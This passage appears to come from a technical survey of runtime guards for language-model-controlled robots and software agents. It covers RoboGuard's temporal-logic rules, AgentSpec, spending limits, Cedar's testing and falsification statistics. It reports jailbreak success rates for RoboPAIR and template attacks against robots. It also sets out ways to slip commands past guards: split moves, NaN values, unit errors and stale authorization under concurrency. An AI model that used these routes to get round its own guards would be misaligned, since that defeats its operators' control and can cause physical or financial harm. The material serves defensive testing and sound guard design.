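The developers then put the same rules in a prompt of about 700 tokens, with no checks in code. This time 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command, and every model failed at least once. Nine of the 15 were single moves across more than half the range, and four were targets outside it. This is good evidence for putting such rules in code.

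### What the 200 trials tested

The result is weaker evidence about the checks themselves. The 50 scenarios come with the software as a fixed file, and none changed in response to a refusal. *APEXA* does not state who or what wrote them. Because the checks are deterministic, the result is also zero with no language model running. Using four models therefore adds little evidence, and the test amounts to 50 cases rather than 200.

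Running the test without a model avoids trials that end safely only because no command reached the guard. A live model may decline a request itself, or the connection may lose the command, which the developers have seen happen in ordinary use.

The correct answer in all 50 scenarios is a refusal, so a guard that refused every command would also get a perfect score. A tester also needs commands that the guard should accept, like the 631 ordinary scripts in the ion-trap test. APEXA's wider benchmark includes ten motor tasks, but the developers left large-scale scoring of models on it to a later study.

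The test's guard coverage is reasonably good for rules, since each check has a kind of scenario aimed at it. Its coverage of boundaries is less clear, because the paper does not report how many commands were at a limit or just past it. The only target position it gives is 999, which is probably far outside the range of most motors and would not reveal a limit that was wrong by a millimeter.

Some scenarios involve several commands, but the published descriptions of the five checks all concern one motor command at a time. This leaves some questions open:

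- If the guard refuses a move across 60% of the range, would it accept two moves of 30% in a row?
- Can a new jog start as soon as the last one reaches its maximum duration?
- Can two motors make permitted moves that bring the parts they carry into contact?

These are possible flaws that have not been tested. A yes to the first question could be harmless if the half-range rule is only there to catch typing mistakes. Other equipment may already prevent the collision in the third. Still, most of the failures in the prompt-only test were large single moves, so splitting a move in two is an obvious thing for an adaptive tester to try.

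Such a test would be fairly easy to build. The guard is supposed to return an informative error with each refusal, so a language model could read the error, revise the command and try again. The simulator would then check the resulting motion against a separate specification.

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) give advice from the same facility that would help with dangerous sequences of commands. They recommend limiting how often an agent can send commands and refusing new commands to an instrument that is busy. They also suggest giving the agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen location, instead of separate tools for the motors, shutter and detector. With fewer steps, the agent has fewer ways to put them in a dangerous order.

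In tests by Wang and colleagues, the limits in their ion-trap filter held even when a script built up a value over many loops or replayed a recorded sequence. The researchers also predicted the filter's decision on each script, which makes an unexpected approval easy to spot.

One problem they describe is that the filter stores its approvals, so after an operator tightens a limit, a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator clears the stored approval. Any guard that stores approvals needs a test that approves a command, tightens the limit, and submits the same command again.

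### Rules written for each scene

Numeric limits work well for a motor, but not for a rule such as "do not block the exit". A robot has to know where the exit is, and what counts as blocking depends on the building. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to handle rules of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A designer writes general rules. The main tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
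2. The robot keeps a map of the places and objects around it.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map and writes specific rules for the scene. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule directly.
4. Fixed code compares the robot's plan with the specific rules. If the plan breaks one, the code replaces it with behavior that satisfies them all.

The specific rules are formulas in *linear temporal logic* (LTL). Like STL, LTL has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", but it deals with the order of steps, not with seconds or measured quantities. A typical rule is "always, do not go to region 1". The code turns the formulas into a small state machine and runs the plan through it one action at a time. The plan passes if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

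Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, including entering a restricted area and colliding with a person. They used ten wordings of each task in each of three simulated environments, for 210 trials per type of attack. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, planned the robot's actions and wrote the rules.

The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to write a request and revise it over five rounds. The table shows how often an unsafe plan went ahead.

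| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, given the guard's decisions | no figure | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, given the decisions and the map | no figure | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, given the decisions and the rules | no figure | 3.8% |
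| RoboPAIR, given all three | no figure | 5.2% |

The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks with the guard on. In a smaller test on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the guard was off and with none when it was on.

The last four rows are a better test than a fixed list, because the attacker could learn from each refusal. An attacker who can read the rules can look for places and objects that no rule covers. The failure rate rises as the attacker learns more, but only from about five failures in 210 trials (2.3%) to about 11 (5.2%), so chance could explain the difference. Five rounds is also a short search, and a newer model with thousands of attempts might do much better.

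### Correct enforcement of the wrong rule

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the enforcement step always produces a plan that satisfies the formulas. As with a recoverable set, this holds whatever plan the robot's language model proposes. But the proof takes the formulas as given, so a missing or badly written rule can still let the robot do something dangerous.

The failures in the table therefore come from the rules. Ravichandran and colleagues found that the model had trouble with rules about the order of events and with objects whose danger depends on how someone uses them. A hammer, for instance, can be a tool or a weapon.

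A reasonable rule can fail. As an invented example, suppose the model writes "whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must eventually do something else" to keep the robot from blocking an exit. A plan that ends with "go to the exit" breaks this rule, but a plan to go to the exit and then inspect the door satisfies it, even though the robot is still in the doorway. RoboGuard's formulas refer to the robot's commands, not its position, so inspecting the door counts as doing something else.

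Another experiment varied how the model wrote the rules but kept the enforcement code the same. In the office environment, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time when the rule-writing model reasoned step by step. The success rate rose to 12.8% when the model had to write formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when its output was made more random. Since the enforcement code didn't change, the increase came from worse rules.

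RoboGuard did much worse in a test by another group, reported in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). It accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands and refused 21 of 83 safe ones. In a separate set of 30 hazardous household tasks, it accepted 28.

The household tasks were dangerous in ways that are easy to miss. Some combined things that are harmless alone, some left out important information, and some created a danger for later. For example, a command to bring someone a bottle breaks no obvious rule, but the robot may lack information about what is in the bottle. Most requests in the original tests were for things that one of the three general rules clearly prohibits, which probably explains much of the difference.

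Obi and colleagues compared RoboGuard with their own system, SafeGate, on tasks they had written, so 39% is not a neutral estimate of RoboGuard's failure rate. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones.

In SafeGate, a language model lists the possible hazards, and fixed code then accepts the command, rejects it or asks a person. It asks a person when a hazard has no matching safety template or when critical information is missing. RoboGuard, by contrast, allows anything that no rule covers. SafeGate's approach is safer when the model lists a hazard that the designers did not plan for, but it does not help if the model misses the hazard.

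### How often models write the wrong formula

Newer models are better at writing formulas, but they still make mistakes. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate English instructions into LTL. They counted an answer as correct only if it allowed exactly the same sequences of events as the intended formula.

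| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Complex nested sentences | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Even 97.2% may not be enough when a scene needs several rules. If a scene needs ten and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.972¹⁰ ≈ 75%.

Some wrong rules are too strict, so they aren't dangerous. But RoboGuard's model has a harder task than these translators. It has to work out which rules a scene needs from something as vague as "do not harm anyone", while the translators start from an instruction that already states the requirement.

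Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents a translator that rejects formulas that have bad syntax, that nothing can satisfy, or that everything satisfies. These checks caught 28.4% of its errors. The other 71.6% were valid formulas with the wrong meaning.

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors. In 41%, the formula grouped its parts incorrectly. In another 28%, it used the wrong one of several similar operators, such as the two versions of "until". For the rule "keep the shutter closed until the operator confirms", the strong version requires the operator to confirm at some point, while the weak version also allows the shutter to stay closed forever. Both formulas are sensible, so only someone who knows what the rule is for can tell which is right.

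The translator was based on an older, small model and got only 27.8% of the formulas right, so its overall error rate is a poor guide to current systems. The checks have the same limitation with any model, because a formula can be consistent and still express the wrong rule.

### Numbers that pass every comparison

A correct rule can still let a bad value through. Computers use the value *not a number* (NaN) for undefined results, such as infinity minus infinity, and many programs also use it for a missing sensor reading. Testing whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to a number always returns false, so a rule that rejects only values above a limit will accept NaN.

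Suppose a guard has a speed limit of 50 mm per second. There are two natural ways to write the rule:

- Reject the command if speed > 50.
- Accept the command only if speed ≤ 50.

For ordinary numbers, these do the same thing. If the speed is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the first rule accepts the command and the second rejects it. (The second rule still needs a lower bound, because −200 is also less than 50.)

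DAM's *Adversarial Testing*, a documentation page for a program that checks robot commands, lists five checks that used to accept NaN. They covered joint position, joint speed, keep-out zones, orientation and the speed of the robot's hand. All five now treat NaN and infinity as violations.

Guards that correct a value can turn an invalid input into a valid command. In Python, a common way to keep a position *x* between 5 and 80 mm is `max(5, min(x, 80))`. If *x* is NaN, the result is 5, and the motor is told to drive to the low end of its range. If the programmer writes `min(80, x)` instead, the result is 80, and the motor is told to drive to the high end.

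**Rounding** can also move a value across a limit. Most computers cannot store 0.1 exactly, so adding it ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. A guard that refuses further steps once the total reaches 1 mm would therefore allow an eleventh step of 0.1 mm. Counting whole motor steps avoids this. A tester should try values just below, at and just above each limit, and should check the value that reaches the motor, in case something rounds it after the guard's check.

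Tests for unit errors also need to check the output. If the limit is 50 mm and a command arrives as 0.06 in meters, the guard compares 0.06 with 50 and allows the command, but the motor moves 60 mm. Repeating the guard's comparison would not find this error, so the test has to measure how far the simulated motor moves.

A limit can also be missing. Some motor controllers treat a pair of limits set to zero as "no limits", so a blank configuration file could turn the check off. The tester should remove each limit in turn and confirm that the guard does not run without it.

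DAM treats a check that crashes or takes too long as a refusal, and a single refusal overrides any number of approvals from other checks. Its tests run automatically whenever the code changes, which stops old faults from returning. The tests are all fixed cases for now, but a randomized search is planned.

APEXA's scenarios include invalid speeds, but the paper does not mention missing values or NaN, so it is also unclear whether the five checks handle them. Adding a few cases to the existing test file would settle this.

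## Rules on the tool calls of software agents

Software agents use tool calls to send email, edit files, query databases and make payments. A guard on a motor can compare a position with a limit, but whether a tool call is acceptable often depends on the recipient or on what the agent did earlier. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about such calls.

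Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response if they all hold. The program can keep the decision in fixed code by stopping the agent or carrying out a preset action, or it can hand the decision over by asking the user or having a language model reconsider.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule has three lines:

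- **Trigger:** the agent is about to make a transfer.
- **Check:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforce:** ask the user.

If the agent has picked the right Bob, the rule's condition is false and the program sends the money. If it has picked a new colleague with the same name, the program pauses and the user can cancel. Checking a rule takes a few milliseconds, while the code agent in the tests ran for 25 seconds on average.

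Most of the difficulty is in the rule's condition. A person or a language model has to write "is a family member" as a Python function, which needs a correct list of relatives. The rule also doesn't check the amount, and a call that triggers no rule goes ahead.

### Where AgentSpec's test cases came from

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent, using test cases from existing benchmarks.

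| Agent | Test cases | Result with the rules on |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec, 30 in each of 25 categories | flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run |
| Controls a robot arm | 250 hazardous tasks from SafeAgentBench | no hazardous task completed |
| Drives a car | 8 law-breaking scenarios from FixDrive | no law broken |

None of the proposers adapted. The first two agents worked through a fixed list of harmful requests, and nobody reworded a request after a refusal. The driving software was cooperative, since its only goal was to finish its journey.

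The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of risky code, but they flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79%. The share rises to 91% excluding two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested bug. Most of the remaining misses were in the side-channel vulnerability category, where the rule flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers also reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they looked harmless.

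In the other 328 cases the agent never tried to run a program, so the guard had nothing to check. The agent ran no code for any of the 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the test provides no evidence about the rule against deleting them. Only one program tested the rule against adding a risky shortcut to a system file. Feeding prepared programs straight to the guard would have tested both rules properly.

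The robot arm's results are more convincing. Without rules, the arm completed 79% of the tasks that would break or drop something, and with rules it completed none. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule covered 96 hazardous tasks by letting the agent pour liquid only onto objects on a list of suitable ones, such as houseplants. This is a sensible way to write the rule because it also blocks pouring onto objects that nobody thought of.

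The driving rules came from FixDrive, which also supplied the scenarios. Passing all eight scenarios therefore shows that AgentSpec can express and apply those rules, but it is weak evidence of how AgentSpec would handle other road situations.

### What a guard can enforce

Guards of this kind cannot enforce some requirements, however carefully the rules are written. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of a guard that watches a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one.

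Schneider's first example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The guard needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no valid move for a "send", so the guard halts the program if it attempts one. Schneider calls a guard in this form a *security automaton*.

These guards can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property rules out some bad event, and every violation shows up after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. Several reasonable requirements fail this test, and one passes it but is still unenforceable:

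| Requirement | Enforceable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a file | Yes | The guard can stop the message |
| After taking payment, a seller does nothing except deliver | Yes | The guard can stop any other action |
| Every payment leads to delivery | No | Delivery could always still come later |
| Nobody waits more than 100 program steps | Yes | Halting the program stops the count |
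| Nobody waits more than 10 seconds | No | The guard cannot stop the clock |
| Outputs reveal nothing about a secret | No | It depends on what the outputs would have been with a different secret |

For the last kind of rule, a guard can only enforce a stricter version. For example, blocking every message after an agent reads a file prevents leaks from that file, but it also blocks harmless messages.

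Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, lessen this drawback by tracking which files hold sensitive data. Their guard runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records what it reads and writes. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits them. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but the guard allows the first and blocks the second because the report now contains confidential data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the guard treats the second file as containing data from the first. This is sometimes wrong, but it makes the guard too strict rather than too lenient.

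On two benchmarks of coding agents, the guard blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through things the guard does not trace, such as databases, and attacks that break no data-flow rule. The runs were recordings, so no agent could react to a refusal. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses recordings so that researchers can compare several policies on the same behavior.

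Later researchers studied *edit automata*, monitors that can also hold back or insert actions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Its monitor can drop a call, change the call's contents or insert a request for the user's consent.

A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce more rules than one that cannot. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of requiring that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. A guard that has to answer immediately cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it also blocks payments that the agent would have confirmed.

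If a payment call is held until the agent confirms it, an agent that needs the receipt before confirming would wait forever. A practical substitute is to block new payments while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This rule is a safety property, so an ordinary guard can enforce it, and at most one payment can remain unconfirmed.

Schneider shows that several guards working together enforce all of their separate policies at once. They do not enforce a joint policy unless someone writes one, so two correct pump guards can still allow a double dose.

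### A spending limit over several calls

Suppose an agent may spend $100 a day, and its guard refuses any single payment above $100. The table compares this guard with one that stores the day's total and accepts a payment only if the new total would be at most $100.

| Payment proposed | Guard without memory | Guard with memory | Total stored after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | accept | accept | $40 |
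| $40 | accept | accept | $80 |
| $40 | accept | refuse | $80 |
| $20 | accept | accept | $100 |

The first guard lets the agent spend $140. Lowering its limit on each payment would not help, because a guard without memory must treat identical payments the same way. If it accepts one payment of *a* dollars, it accepts every repeat, and the total passes the $100 daily limit once there are more than 100 ÷ *a* payments. With $5 payments, that happens on the 21st. A guard without memory can enforce the daily limit only by refusing every payment.

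One stored number is enough to fix this if it tracks the quantity that the specification limits. Ray's version keeps a separate total for each recipient and each day, so an agent paying ten recipients could spend ten times the limit. The totals also reset at the end of each day, which recreates the pump's problem if the specification's limit applies to any 24-hour period.

AgentSpec can use memory too, because its conditions can take the agent's earlier steps as input. The pouring rule depends on this because the command is just "pour", so the guard has to get the target from an earlier step such as "find laptop".

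Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, considers only the current request. Amazon has extended it with memory in Dogwood, whose rules can count earlier calls or add up their values. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. As written, the rule lets one approval cover any number of identical sales in the following hour. If each approval should cover only one sale, the rule also has to count the sales.

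When a Dogwood rule counts calls to the action it is deciding on, the count includes the current call, so a rule meant to allow three calls could easily allow only two.

The memory covers one session and at most 24 hours. AWS warns that such a limit does not cover everything a caller does, so a company-wide budget needs a separate record. The service ends open sessions when an administrator changes the rules. This avoids the problem in the ion-trap filter, where an old approval could stay valid after the limit was tightened.

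InfoQ (2026) points out that such rules are worthless without a trustworthy log of events. It reports that rules about what must eventually happen are planned for Dogwood but not yet implemented. Schneider's result implies that refusing calls will not be enough to enforce them.

Fixed code can't enforce some rules, even with a perfect memory. *Sapien* gives the example of requiring an email to summarize a document faithfully, which nobody can define exactly enough for code to check.

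### When the facts change after the check

A guard with memory can still approve too much if two calls arrive at about the same time. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day:

1. Agent A asks to transfer 1 credit. The guard reads a total of 9 and approves.
2. Agent B asks to transfer 1 credit from another account. The first transfer has not gone through yet, so the guard reads 9 again and approves.
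3. Both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11 credits.

Each answer was correct when the guard gave it. Peng and Wu call this *stale authorization*. The repair for the two pumps can have the same problem. If both guards share a log that shows 20 mL, each can approve another 10 mL before either records its dose, and the patient gets 40 mL. Sharing memory prevents this only if nothing can change between the check and the dose.

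Peng and Wu tested 256 competing transfers against a budget that had room for 50. In one set-up, a program looked up the total, passed it to Cedar for a decision, and then made the transfer. On average, about 81 transfers went through. Cedar applied its rule correctly, but the total it received was out of date.

There are two main repairs. The system can check the limit and make the transfer in a single database transaction, so that no competing transfer can come between them. Or it can reserve the money when it approves the request and release it if the transfer does not happen. With either method, exactly 50 transfers went through.

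Reservations matter most when a person has to approve the request, because the delay is much longer. In one test, a system that rechecked the budget after approval never overspent, but competing transfers always used the money first, so every approved request failed. When the system reserved the money instead, every approved request succeeded. Neither method fully covers an outside service that cannot take part in the transaction, such as a bank's payment system.

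The workloads in these tests followed a script and involved no language model. The researchers made conflicts common by having many requests share a budget, but they did not search for the worst timing. A tester can search for it directly, and repeat otherwise rare timings, by pausing one call after its check, completing a second call, and then letting the first continue.

Some facts do not exist yet when the first check runs. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a care robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms. A guard can check the caregiver's authority before the robot sets off, but it needs current information to check whether a room is closed for a medical procedure, and it can check for a collision only while the robot moves. The paper concludes that safety needs three separate layers,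 but its argument also allows a single program that checks at all three stages, so the timing of the checks seems to matter more than the number of components.

### How Amazon tests Cedar

The engine that applies the rules can itself have faults. Cedar's engine denies a request unless a rule permits it, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the language model as an untrusted actor, so it matters that the engine applies the rules correctly.

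Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how Amazon checks it. The developers wrote the core of Cedar twice. One version is a short, readable model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The other is the production code, written in Rust and about nine times as long. They proved properties of the model, for example that "forbid" always wins and that the order of the rules makes no difference. They then used *differential testing* to compare the two versions:

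1. Generate a random policy, a set of users and data, and a request.
2. Give all of them to both versions.
3. Compare the answers. If they differ, at least one version is wrong or the intended behavior is unclear.

The tests run for six hours a day on each target and usually try millions of inputs. For parts with no model, such as the code that reads policies, the developers test general properties. For instance, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy.

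Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and the random tests exposed 21. In one case, the production code accepted a form of internet address that the model rejected. In another, the error was in the model. The code and the model also computed different lengths for the same text, because there are several ways to count characters, and the developers eventually dropped the length feature.

### Why the generator decides what the test covers

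If a program generates the policy, data and request independently, they rarely fit together. The policy might look up the owner of a file when the data contains no files. Almost every test then ends in an error, and the main logic goes untested.

Disselkoen and colleagues therefore first generate a *schema*, which lists the kinds of users, objects and actions that exist, and then generate data, policies and requests that follow it. But policies that always make sense never test how Cedar handles errors, so a second generator produces policies that refer to real objects but may misuse them. The developers had hoped that the second generator would be enough on its own, because their testing tool favors inputs that reach new code. But the first generator found bugs faster, and they kept both.

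Although the tests ran every line of the target code, 35.5% of the conditions from the first generator were just "true" or "false", so about a third of the policies tested very little. A new generator that builds many kinds of expression reduced the share of these constant conditions to 9.7%.

The paper lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. Three were in functions that no test called, and three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically produce. The tests never generated an input that triggered the other three. One of these was a mistake in the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which many access rules depend on. Another could make the policy checker run forever, and the developers found it only while writing a proof.

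Differential testing cannot find a gap in a policy, because both versions apply the same wrong rule and agree.

*Cedar* (2024) also describes a translation of policies into logic, which lets a solver check whether a rewritten policy still allows exactly the same requests. A tester could write the specification as a second policy and have the solver look for any request that one allows and the other denies. This check covers all possible requests, which random testing cannot do. But it considers one request at a time, so it could not find the problem with the daily limit.

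### Looking for unsafe sequences before deployment

Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, look for dangerous combinations of calls by asking the agent itself. An agent already has a description of its tools and permission to use them, so it is well placed to suggest how they could cause harm together. The process has four steps:

1. The agent lists sequences of tool calls that could break a security principle.
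2. It writes a test for each sequence and runs it in a controlled environment, to see whether the harm really occurs.
3. A language model turns each confirmed sequence into a restriction on the agent's environment.
4. The agent runs the same test again to see whether the restriction blocks it.

The second step matters because language models also suggest impossible sequences. In the trial, the agent at first described attacks that relied on tools it did not have.

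Chen and Cong tried the method on one coding agent, Aider, running on GPT-4o. The agent usually wrote working tests, but very few of the restrictions worked. These were rules for SELinux, a security system built into Linux, and most referred to file labels that did not exist. The trial therefore shows that the process is possible, but not how many dangerous sequences it would find. Newer models would probably write better rules.

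The agent here has the same aim as a violation-seeking proposer, but the method assumes that it will honestly report what it finds. The last step is also easy to pass because it repeats the test that produced the restriction. A rule that blocks only that exact sequence would pass, as would one that blocks all file access. A stronger version would have the agent search again with the restriction in place, and would also run some ordinary tasks.

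### Judging consequences

The guards described so far check a call, alone or with its history, against a rule. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) instead defines failure by what happens in the world, and its guard predicts whether a call will lead to failure. In one example, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living.

The *margin* is the distance from failure, here the balance minus the cost of living. For each proposed action, the guard estimates the lowest margin that would follow if the agent did everything it could to stay safe from then on. If that margin is positive, the guard allows the action. Otherwise a fallback policy chooses another action, since doing nothing is not always safe. This is the idea of a recoverable set, applied to an agent that receives its information as text.

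Suppose the balance is $2,300, the cost of living is $1,500 and no income is due. The assistant proposes a contract that costs $300 now and $300 in each of the next two months, with no right to cancel. The margin above the cost of living would be $500 after the first payment, $200 after the second and −$100 after the third. A rule that checks only today's balance would accept the contract, but a predictive guard should refuse it because the assistant cannot later avoid the last payment.

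Nobody can calculate these margins exactly for a realistic agent, so Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to estimate them. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, their guards predicted failures more accurately than guards trained on text labels or one-step outcomes, and did not reduce task performance. The same guard can work with different agents.

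As with the learned filters for robots, the guarantee does not cover the guard's estimate of later costs. A tester could search for purchases where this estimate is too low by finding actions the guard rates as safe and simulating them far enough ahead to see the resulting balance.

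## What a search that finds nothing shows

A team that attacks a guard for a month without success could put any of three claims in its report:

- We found no violation.
- Violations are rare when the proposals come from this source.
- No violation exists.

The first claim only describes the test, and it is usually the only one that a search that finds nothing supports. The second is an estimate, which means little until the team states how often the source produces each kind of proposal. The third covers every sequence that any proposer could send. It matters most against an optimizing proposer, which needs only one violation and can then repeat it.

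### The steam condenser

LLM-Falsifier failed to violate the limits on pressure in the steam condenser. In the 2026 competition, five other tools tried, and Khandait and colleagues list no success for any of them: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo. The Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox entered two search methods, ConBO-LS and Part-X, so six methods were tried. In the free format alone, they were allowed about 95,000 simulations in total.

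FReaK violated the requirement in all ten trials in 2025. It needed 45.1 simulations on average, with a median of 29, according to the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so someone who read only that year's report could easily conclude that the requirement holds.

FReaK probably succeeded because it solves for the worst input over the whole run at once. If a violation needs several coordinated changes, a method that improves its input a little at a time may never get near it. Most of the other methods follow the same robustness score, so they can fail for the same reason, and six such failures are much weaker evidence that no violation exists than six independent tests would be.

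### The rule of three

Random sampling can support the claim that violations are rare. Let *p* be the chance that one random sequence of proposals violates the specification. If *n* sequences are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

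p ≈ 3/n.

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate after 3,000 trials without a violation, because a higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that the test detects every violation. Trials in a guided search are not independent. Simulated annealing might spend all 1,500 of its simulations in one small part of the input space, so 3/1,500 would not be a valid bound on the violation rate.

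The same reasoning applies to whole searches if they are independent. If ten searches all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next one's chance of success is 26%. (This uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for ten trials.) The bound applies only to how well the search works, and a poor search would easily fail ten times on a dangerous system.

A new proposer breaks the second condition. Suppose 100 of the original drug pumps run for two weeks, pass more than 30,000 clock-hour resets, and never exceed the pharmacists' limit. If we treat the resets as independent, the violation rate is below about 0.01% per reset. The hospital then installs a controller that gives three full doses on each side of every reset, and the rate becomes 100%. The earlier bound was correct only for the old controller.

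A weaker bound still holds if the new proposer is similar enough to the old controller. If it is never more than *k* times as likely as the old controller to produce any given sequence, its violation rate is at most *k* times the old rate. With *k* = 10, the pump's bound rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. But an optimizing proposer may always choose a sequence that the old controller produced once in a million resets. Then *k* is at least a million, and the bound is far above 100%, so it no longer limits the violation rate.

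### How Part-X estimates the violating share

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, try to get more out of a failed search. Their method divides the input space into boxes and estimates the share of the space that violates the requirement:

1. Start with one box that covers every permitted input. Simulate some inputs from it and fit a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Bayesian optimization uses, to their robustness.
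2. Use the model to estimate a cautious lower and upper limit for robustness in the box. If the lower limit is above zero, label the box satisfying. If the upper limit is below zero, label it violating. Otherwise leave it undecided.
3. Cut each undecided box in half along a randomly chosen dimension, simulate more inputs in each half, and fit a new model to each.
4. Keep sampling the labeled boxes too, especially those where a violation still looks possible, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
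5. Stop when the simulations run out or when every box has a label or is too small to cut. Then add up the volume in which the models predict negative robustness.

Using a separate model for each box helps when robustness changes abruptly between parts of the space. The map also shows where doubt remains, so a tester can run more simulations there. Part-X can also build its map from another tool's runs, without new simulations.

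The method bounds how much volume it mislabels, but the bounds hold only under three conditions. Robustness must be smooth within pieces of the space, the first samples in a box must produce a model that passes a validation check, and the settings that control each model's smoothness must be known. In practice, software has to estimate those settings from the same few simulations. The volume is also a probability only if every input is equally likely, so the result still applies to only one distribution.

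### A tenth of a foot

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the F-16 simulator by varying the aircraft's starting angles. They ran 50 searches at each of several starting altitudes, with up to 5,000 simulations per search.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Did random sampling find a violation? | Part-X searches that found one | Part-X's upper bound on the violating share | Lowest altitude Part-X reached (feet) |
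|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | yes | 50 of 50 | 0.070% | −38.5 |
| 2,338.0 | yes | 35 of 50 | 0.0012% | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | yes | 23 of 50 | 0.0010% | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | no | 4 of 50 | 0.00093% | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | no | 0 of 50 | 0.00088% | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | no | 0 of 50 | 0.000005% | 11.6 |

At 2,300 feet the estimate is very good: Part-X puts the violating share at 0.069%, and random sampling gives 0.068%.

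At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations found no violation, so the rule of three puts the share of violations below 0.0012%. Part-X still found a violation in four searches. At 2,338.5 feet, no search found a violation, though the worst run Part-X found cleared the ground by less than an inch.

Part-X's upper bound on the violating share hardly changed between the two altitudes, and its lower bound was zero at both. Such an estimate therefore cannot distinguish a system with a tiny violating region from one with none, although a single counterexample would show that the region exists.

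### When the printed bound is zero

The 2026 competition report also gives Part-X's estimates, carried over from 2025. The table shows some of them for the fixed input format. It lists successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. Part-X could use up to 2,000 simulations per trial, and the other methods up to 1,500.

| Requirement | Part-X | Part-X's upper bound on the violating share | Random search | Best other result |
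|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 (30.5) | 0.056% | 0 | GLLMPro, 10 (1.0) |
| AT52 | 10 (66.5) | 0 | 10 (74.1) | ARIsTEO, 10 (8.5) |
| CCx | 10 (607.1) | 0 | 6 (396.7) | CRLFal, 10 (39.8) |
| CC4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | CRLFal, 8 (43.6) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 0.0027% | no figure | none succeeded |

The zeros for AT52 and CCx cannot be right. Part-X found an input that violates AT52, the second-gear version of AT51, in all ten trials, and the validation software confirmed each violation. Random search needed 74.1 simulations on average to find one, so about 1.3% of random inputs violate AT52. For CCx, which requires a minimum gap between every pair of neighboring cars, random search found six violations in about 8,400 simulations, or roughly one in 1,400.

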